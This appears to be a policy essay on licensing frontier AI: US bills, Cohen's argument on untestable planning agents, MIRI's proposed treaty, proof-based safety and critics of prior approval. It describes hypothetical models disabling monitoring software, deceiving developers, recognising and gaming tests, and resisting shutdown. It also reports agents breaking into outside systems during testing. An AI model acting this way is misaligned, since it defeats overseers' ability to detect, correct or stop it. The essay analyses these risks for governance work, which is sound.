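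The AI industry could also run its own regulator. In finance, almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. An AI version could update its tests quickly and make every member meet them, and developers couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. But the industry would then help write the standard as well as pay for the inspection. FINRA also has a clearer task than an AI body would, since an examiner can tell from a broker's records whether client money is missing.

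### What the July FRONTIER Act would require

The original FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but its strictest duties apply only to the richest developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to check whether it has followed the framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire an IVO to judge whether its framework and precautions are good enough.

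A developer needs an auditor only if it exceeds both limits, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion on a model, keep it in-house, sell almost nothing, and never need one. The government could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have no auditor's reports to alert it to the danger.

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, must find every part of the plan adequate. The developer must then give the IVO access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't withhold a bad report from the government. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days.

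The IVO applies the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, this test allows a very dangerous model to pass if it is useful enough. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring benefits worth $300 billion, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The definition sets no ceiling on the risk itself, though the regulator could write stricter minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

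A bad report does not automatically stop a release. Within two weeks, the developer must say what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines developers for obstructing an IVO, failing to answer it or not hiring one. It leaves the under secretary to decide by regulation when a developer must carry out a correction.

An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified fall below the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This is the accountability for real-world outcomes that Freedman has in mind, and it should work for faults that show up often, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a careless auditor approves a model with a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, there is a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe in five years (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). For a careful auditor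 whose model carries a tenth of that risk, the chance is 99 per cent. The government would usually be unable to tell the two auditors apart until a catastrophe had happened.

Victims could not make up for this by suing. The bill gives a licensed IVO immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would insure themselves against a catastrophe in order to offer audits, but immunity this broad removes most of an IVO's financial reason to be careful.

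### How the government would block a model

The July bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The definition requires the risk to be present, rather than the catastrophe, so a secretary could argue that a model with a serious hidden fault qualifies as soon as somebody discovers the fault, even if no disaster is about to happen. A developer would certainly contest that reading.

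The secretary can first issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days. To renew it, the secretary needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Courts can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

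An order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order exempts them. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so a fault in the first might otherwise pass to a successor that the order doesn't cover.

Incomplete evidence may not be enough to keep a model suspended. Suppose an IVO suspects from a few strange logs that a model is disabling the software that monitors it. Engineers investigate for two months and cannot explain the logs. Under the July bill, the provisional order expires after 45 days, and the secretary then needs a written finding with a factual basis to keep the model suspended. If models needed approval before release, the unexplained logs would be a reason to withhold approval, and the developer would have to explain them.

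### The later bills

Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor by itself. It also lets states pass stronger laws, whereas the July version would have stopped them from imposing their own duties on developers over catastrophic risk. Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that its sweeping limits on state law would make it harmful on balance. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December.

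An outline of the SAFE AI Act came out the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a full discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had already praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

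Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, which *Politico* published on 16 October. Hashim (2026) criticizes the bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | What standard applies | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed IVOs | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Barred |
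| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Private evaluators that certify themselves | None that the Commerce Department can set | The department asks a federal court for an order | Barred |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | IVOs | No binding federal safety standard | The government blocks a dangerous model | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act, December | IVOs | The regulator's conditions for approval | The regulator withholds approval | Allowed |
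| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary blocks release or orders a halt | Allowed |

MONITOR comes closest to the licensing Altman recommended in 2023. A developer would have to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model, so the burden would be on the developer. But because the requirement applies to release, it may not cover a model the developer uses only internally.

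The SAFE draft deals with that problem by having government evaluators test a model before the developer uses it internally as well as before release. Officials would also depend less on evidence the developer chose to give them. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills now before Congress. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would be useful even if nobody could tell whether a model was aligned, because they would give people more time to notice a problem and more chances to intervene.

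Anthropic's draft puts the burden most firmly on the government. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, separate from anything an evaluator found, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. According to Hashim, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

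There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. An administration that dislikes a company could use a vague safety power to punish it, and a judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Hashim also thinks the draft has good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But a judge would decide a technical question from scratch while the model stayed in use, and the draft would prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft therefore lacks equivalents of the published rules and quick grounding power that make delegation workable in aviation. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

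The statutory routes are slow. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. If the July FRONTIER Act had become law on 1 January 2027, its rules for licensing IVOs would have been due at the end of June. Even if the government had licensed the first IVO that day, developers would have had until mid-2028 to hire one, and the first report might have arrived at the end of that year. The White House's voluntary deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December 2026.

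States may act sooner. In November a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for state powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on its recommendations in January, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### What these bills would have a regulator find

The yearly audit in the July FRONTIER Act produces a finding about procedure. The IVO's assessment goes further and produces a finding about risk, and an emergency order is a finding that the risk is too high. MONITOR's approval and the SAFE draft's power to block unacceptably dangerous models also concern risk. Neither the text of the July bill nor the published accounts of the other proposals call for a finding that a model is aligned.

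The July bill addresses some of the behaviour that worries alignment researchers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But these risks count only if they could contribute to a single incident above the bill's thresholds for casualties or damage. A model that routinely hid its mistakes from a bank's engineers would be misaligned, but its developer could still truthfully report that it posed no catastrophic risk.

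Developers would also have 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The bill excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and counts other cases only if they show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Excluding tests makes some sense, because developers might run fewer of them if they had to report every one that provoked deception. But the first signs of a deceptive model might then appear only in the developer's own account of its test results.

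A regulator with the power to set standards could later demand evidence about a model's aims. MONITOR and the SAFE draft allow more scope for this than Anthropic's draft, under which such a demand would require a new act of Congress.

The legal question closest to alignment comes from the SAFE draft's rules on liability for unintended actions. A court might have to decide what the developer intended and whether the model departed from it in one case, which is much easier than predicting how the model will behave in all other cases.

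## The case that no licence could certify alignment

All these proposals depend on an official, assessor or auditor being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Some researchers think nobody can do this for the most capable AI agents with present methods, and want governments to stop developers from building such agents.

### Agents that tests cannot clear

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and two people who see a good deal of use in regulators. Russell wants reactor-style limits on risk, and Hadfield helped to propose licensed private regulators.

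The argument concerns long-term planning agents. Such an agent makes plans, and prefers one plan to another if it expects that plan to serve its goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for success, on long tasks. Michael Cohen explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. It has five premises:

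- The agent chooses the plan it expects to bring the most reward over the long run.
- People might interfere with the reward or switch the agent off, so a plan that prevents this brings more reward.
- A sufficiently capable agent could carry out such a plan.
- The agent could also recognise a test, and would work out that its developer will release it only if it passes.
- Nobody knows how to build an agent that could escape human control but would decline to.

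If the premises are true, a dangerous agent will behave as well in a test as a safe one, so passing is not evidence that an agent is safe. Testers can't find out by giving the agent a real chance to escape, because it might succeed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not build these agents above a certain level of capability until somebody can verify that they are safe.

Testers might instead trick the agent into believing that a simulation is real. Cohen expects this to work on weaker agents and to fail on the first one that recognises the simulation, even if hundreds of papers have reported success by then. Researchers have since found that frontier models often recognise when they are being tested.

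The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a company rewards an agent whenever a customer rates its help highly. The agent could earn good ratings by helping customers, or it could seize control of the rating system and give itself the maximum for ever. Cohen thinks a very capable agent would seize control and then guard the system against anyone who might take it back. But training reinforces behaviour that earned reward in the past, and the model may end up caring about something other than reward, such as pleasing customers. Cohen concedes that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody knows exactly why. Still, an agent with a different long-term goal could also have a reason to resist people who stood in its way.

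The argument does not cover all AI. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because improving them only makes them more like a person. Cohen has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens. Influencing the outside world would therefore not increase its reward, though most businesses would find such an agent inconvenient.

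On the podcast, Cohen called the chatbots of the time an "unholy hybrid" that got its strength from imitating human text and had only weak reinforcement learning on top. Six days after the recording, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Developers have since relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning, including for agents that work for hours, so the exemption now covers a smaller share of frontier models.

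Cohen would turn the argument into a rule by having officials list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and estimate the computing power and training methods that could produce them. Cohen admits this would also stop some harmless systems. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

### Getting it right the first time

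The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

Passages quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed, so developers can watch it fail and correct it. In the second, it can do both, and a serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it. Developers can collect safety evidence only in the first period, but they need it to hold in the second.

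In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares testing an AI to decide whether to license it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may repay the ten dollars because so little isn't worth stealing.

Yudkowsky's argument, unlike Cohen's, doesn't require an agent that recognises tests. NASA's Mars Observer, for example, failed with no deception involved. Engineers lost contact with the $813 million spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground could have reproduced those eleven months exactly. The engineers also had reliable physics to work from, whereas AI developers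 have no comparably reliable theory.

Developers can retrain a faulty model only as long as the model doesn't prevent it. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake.

### Whether earlier failures teach enough

The best reply is that AI will not jump from one period to the other. In the discussion of *A non-review*, an alignment researcher describes a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more important work. The first catastrophic failure would be a surprise only if every earlier model had hidden its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, so the researcher expects a series of visible failures of growing size. A commenter on *Irretrievability*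 quotes another alignment researcher, Sam Marks, as suggesting that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

This reply contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that evidence from weaker systems doesn't carry over to stronger ones. Events in 2026 give the reply some support, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. The failures were visible and fell far short of catastrophe, so developers and governments could learn from them.

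Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from such failures, but doubts that they learn enough. When a developer catches a model scheming and retrains it, the scheming may have stopped or become too subtle for the developer's monitoring to detect. The final test of that monitoring comes only when a model really could take over. In reply, the researcher admits that developers might explain away one warning after another and so miss many chances rather than one. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence could insist on an explanation of each warning before the developer went on to a stronger model.

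Others object to Yudkowsky's confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98 per cent likely. Kraus (2025) also treats the book's case as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. But MIRI's policy does not depend on a probability that high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

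### What MIRI would have governments do

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reject licensing as an answer to superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it, "including regulators or an international standards body". They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the proposed limits on training.

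| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models.

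To enforce the limits, governments would track new AI chips and locate existing ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Countries could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack their facilities.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Developers could then match today's largest permitted model without approval.

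The middle band of the table is itself a licensing scheme, but its inspectors would only have to check that the run was small enough and used approved methods. That is much easier than judging whether a model is aligned.

When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, recommends that governments at least build an "Off Switch", which consists of the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let them halt dangerous projects worldwide if they later decide to. Governments that doubt MIRI's forecast could support this too.

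### Whether only proof would do

A mathematical proof might show that a system is safe even if tests cannot. David Dalrymple and colleagues, again including Bengio and Russell, set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components: a world model that describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

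A computer that controls the barriers at a railway crossing is a simple example. The world model might include the assumptions that a sensor detects every train a kilometre away, that no train exceeds 160 kilometres an hour, and that the barriers close in 15 seconds. The specification might require closed barriers whenever a train is on the crossing. The fastest train takes 22.5 seconds to reach the crossing, so the verifier can prove that the barriers will close in time.

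If the railway later introduces trains that travel at 250 kilometres an hour, they will reach the crossing in 14.4 seconds, before the barriers have closed. The proof is still valid, but the world model is now wrong. The specification is also flawed, because a computer that never raised the barriers would satisfy it.

Proving software correct used to take a great deal of work. Researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines, finishing in 2009. By 2026 AI models could write long proofs in languages such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a regulator would not need to trust the model that wrote it.

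This makes the verifier much easier to produce but helps far less with writing the specification. A verifier can confirm that a system satisfies a specification, but not that the specification captures what people want. Nobody has expressed "what developers and users legitimately intend" in mathematics. An AI model could draft a specification, but a person would still have to notice what it had left out, and a misaligned model might leave a gap on purpose.

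The world model is also hard to build, because an agent that deals with people needs a model of how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be approximate if it errs on the side of caution, and the detail it needs depends on the use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct it as their surroundings change. This seems promising for a power grid or a factory, where engineers can say fairly precisely what must not happen. Developers could then require a proof for each plan before the agent carried it out. Those proofs would support a finding that the risk was low in that use, even if the agent's aims were bad.

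Yudkowsky, despite wanting far stronger assurance than tests provide, says that mathematics cannot prove AI safe even in principle.

Regulators can reply that they never demand proof. American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a reactor is safe, and the FDA now usually accepts one good trial of a drug. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree that approval need not rest on certainty, since their guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The reply is weaker against Cohen's objection that passing a test is no evidence about a sufficiently capable agent. Scher and colleagues also point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and regulators can accept uncertainty more easily when they know the risk is small.

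### A licence that nobody can yet obtain

Someone can accept everything Cohen says about tests and still favour licensing. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to have a licence and to prove that a system is suitable for release. If no developer can prove this for a long-term planning agent, nobody gets a licence, and the law works as a halt until a developer produces the evidence. On this view, licensing serves a purpose even if the regulator would have to refuse every applicant.

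Cohen's own proposal is similar, because it would relax the ban as the science improved. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee likewise rejected a blanket ban and favoured a restriction lasting "until we can" predict dangerous capabilities (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

In the United States, a licence may be easier to defend in court than a ban on research. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to restrict the publication of research in advance. The main obstacle to requiring approval before release, according to the paper, is likely to be the limits on how agencies make rules.

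A conditional halt would have to begin before training, because a developer could otherwise use a dangerous agent internally. The regulator would have to refuse a licence based on the planned size and method of the training run, as MIRI's inspectors would. A halt in one country might achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

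The hardest part is writing the condition for ending the halt. A law requiring an agent to pass certain tests would encourage the behaviour Cohen describes. Some developers hope that AI will solve alignment by doing the research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous.

MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the halt include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers would have to build that record on weaker systems, since the treaty bans stronger ones. So even MIRI's halt could end only if people came to trust evidence from weaker systems, presumably with a much better theory connecting that evidence to stronger ones.

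## The case against government gatekeeping

Some people share MIRI's doubt that anyone can certify an advanced model as safe. They conclude that governments should not try to certify models at all, whereas MIRI concludes that governments should stop developers from building advanced ones. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, notes that developers with full access to their own models still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A government certificate would therefore offer at most a false sense of security.

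Lyons wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, one of several Washington think tanks that oppose prior approval. These critics mostly accept that the risks are real, but they expect that requiring permission would do more harm than good and that officials would misuse the power.

### A product with no single use

Lyons argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are limited and measurable, while a model's behaviour depends on a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. People more sympathetic to regulation, including Carpenter and Ezell, agree that this makes a model's risks hard to measure. The AI Now Institute observes that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific, testable claims.

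A regulator that approved a model's uses one at a time would have thousands to review, while a single broad approval would cover uses the regulator had never examined. This problem is smaller if the regulator looks only for a few named dangers, since it can check whether a model helps make a pathogen without evaluating unrelated uses. Alignment is harder to certify because an aligned model has to behave as intended in every use.

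### What delay costs

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on Substack, begins with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay says this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year, but it names no study.

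The best-known study of the cost of drug regulation is by the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 examined the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law and what they would have been worth to patients. The loss was much larger than the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs, and he compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

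McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on the study in the same journal two years later, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). There are several reasons to doubt that the law caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs had started to fall before Congress acted, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law, though the fall was smaller. A simple count of new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough.

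Later estimates still suggest that delay can do great harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the faster reviews that drug companies' fees have paid for since 1992. They estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the wider economy as well as people's health.

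None of this gives a figure for AI. Before 1962, a company could sell a drug 60 days after submitting its safety evidence unless the FDA objected. Peltzman therefore measured the cost of proving effectiveness and waiting for approval, whereas the AI bills address danger and do not require developers to prove that a model is useful. A patient waiting for a drug may also have no other treatment, while someone waiting for a new model can keep using the old one.

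The critics' figures on timing need care too. The Substack essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last, but most of those years go on research and trials, not on the FDA's review. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) makes a better comparison with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. Even if reviews of AI models took a fifth as long, the models would be out of date by the time they were approved.

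A three-month review would do less damage. If every developer had to wait that long, users would always get models three months late, but each model would still have its full time on the market. The delay would do more damage if foreign competitors didn't wait. A six-month review could have erased the entire American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

Castro also expects people to turn to open-weight models released abroad. The drug evidence supports this, since Mulligan found that patients make heavy use of untested and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait for approved ones. A regulator that delayed a carefully tested American model could push users towards a less tested foreign one.

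Delay also harms security, because defenders need strong models to find the flaws in their software before attackers do, but an approval law could give them access during a review without a public release. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026, when it kept the model from the public and gave it to a small group of companies to improve their defences. An objection that is harder to answer comes from Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who says in a news report on Encode's website that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and they would lengthen the period in which only the company can examine the model.

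### Blame for the wrong mistake

Families know whom to blame when the FDA approves a drug that kills people, but hardly anyone can identify the people who died because it delayed a drug that would have saved them. The Substack essay calls the deaths from delay an "invisible graveyard" and argues that officials are too cautious because these deaths go unnoticed.

Suppose a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, and releasing it would bring benefit *B* if it is safe and harm *H* if it is dangerous. Release does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit and the harm are equally large, an official should approve any model that is less than 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. But an official who gets ten times as much blame for harm as for lost benefits will act as if *H* were ten times larger, and will refuse any model with more than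 a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous.

But if the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, even an official who ignored blame should refuse a model with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. So the argument works best against strict review of ordinary risks, and is a poor reason to approve a model that might cause a catastrophe.

The essay offers no evidence that officials are always biased this way, and one of its examples suggests otherwise. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS drugs, and by 1992 the agency had introduced accelerated approval. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the FDA's usual 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug with the chance that would do patients the least harm overall. They found the FDA much too strict for pancreatic cancer,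 where the best figure was about 24 to 28 per cent, and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. In AI, some of the richest companies in the world would lose from a delay and would certainly complain about it.

### Power over companies and speech

In June 2026, after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to carry out that it shut the models down. Fable was unavailable for weeks and came back with tighter safeguards after private talks with the White House.

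*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. The government relied on verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards that another company had reported, and it published no standard that a model had to meet. The executive order issued that June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who found a "facially plausible" basis for the action in a 2018 export control law.

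The government and Anthropic were already disputing the safeguards the company wanted on military use of its Claude models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the shutdown was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Castro points out that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have delayed all of Anthropic's new models.

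An administration could also use approval to control models' output. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that when a company needs government approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, which may be reasonable at first but political later. It cites China, where a registration process became a licensing system that gives the government a veto over the output of AI products.

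A finding of alignment would be easier to abuse than most regulatory findings. Outside experts could check whether a model can help make a nerve agent, because that is a question of fact. But an official who certifies a model as aligned also has to decide which intentions are legitimate, and a hostile administration could decide that criticizing its policies is illegitimate.

The Fable episode shows that the danger is real, but it happened without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not remove it. Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he thinks its public reasons and appeals are better than the White House's informal approach. He wants Congress to create a limited system. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not published its framework as of mid-October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

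### What American law allows

The First Amendment limits licensing only if AI models involve protected speech, and lawyers disagree about whether they do. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they do, based on the public's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that nobody communicates through a model's output, since neither the model's maker nor its user has thought of the ideas the output expresses. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that a model's parameters are mainly instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to explain ideas to each other.

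Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, gives the fullest account of how a licensing law might fare in court. The analysis comes from a project that a MIRI researcher supervised, and MIRI presents it as a starting point. Mark expects courts to protect training algorithms and the text people produce with models, but probably not model parameters, and advises legislators to assume strong protection to be safe.

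Courts are most suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before it happens. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but such orders are extremely rare. Courts can uphold a licensing scheme for speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Drug-style approval conflicts with that last condition because it puts the burden of proof on the company.

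A regulator can avoid this problem with content-neutral rules, which do not depend on the subject or opinion expressed. Such a rule need only be substantially related to an important government interest, and courts have accepted highway safety as one. A content-based rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, separates out rules that favour one viewpoint, which courts treat with the most suspicion.

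Mark thinks tests for scheming or power-seeking have a good chance of counting as content-neutral, because they concern a model's conduct. Tests for whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon probably depend on content. But if a court applied the stricter standard to both, it might be more likely to uphold the bioweapon tests, because some judges may find loss of control too speculative. An alignment regulator would therefore have a strong reason to base its tests on actions rather than opinions.

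The regulator would also need clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required explicit authorisation before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark has no doubt that licensing frontier AI is such a question. Since 1984, judges had also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Court ended it in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. A commerce secretary who read "imminent catastrophic risk" in the July FRONTIER Act to cover a hidden fault could not count on a court to defer.

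Even with clear authority, an agency would struggle to keep its tests current. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 days afterwards, and the comment period usually adds one or two months. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. Mark recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from White House review and public comment. That would let the regulator update its tests before they went out of date, but it would also remove some of the checks Londoño wants to keep.

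Mark expects a licensing law to survive if Congress authorises it explicitly, the tests are content-neutral, the standards are clear, and the developer gets a prompt decision and can challenge it in court. Except in an emergency, a developer should also have a hearing before it loses a licence. An executive order that stretched existing law would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

By that measure, the emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act look fairly safe, since they expire, come with a hearing and require the government to produce evidence. The MONITOR Act would be at greater risk if a court treated it as a licence to speak, because it puts the burden on the developer. Open-weight models are harder still to regulate, and Thorlin (2026) finds only "a narrow path" left for federal rules on them in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. Even laws that require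 AI companies to disclose information, rather than obtain a licence, may violate the First Amendment, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

### What the critics would do instead

Castro would give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers and fix the insecure software that makes hacking easy. The Substack essay also favours voluntary testing and early access for defenders. Lyons would rely on companies' concern for their reputations, reinforced by lawsuits. Each case would show which capabilities and design choices cause injuries, and industry standards would develop from the results.

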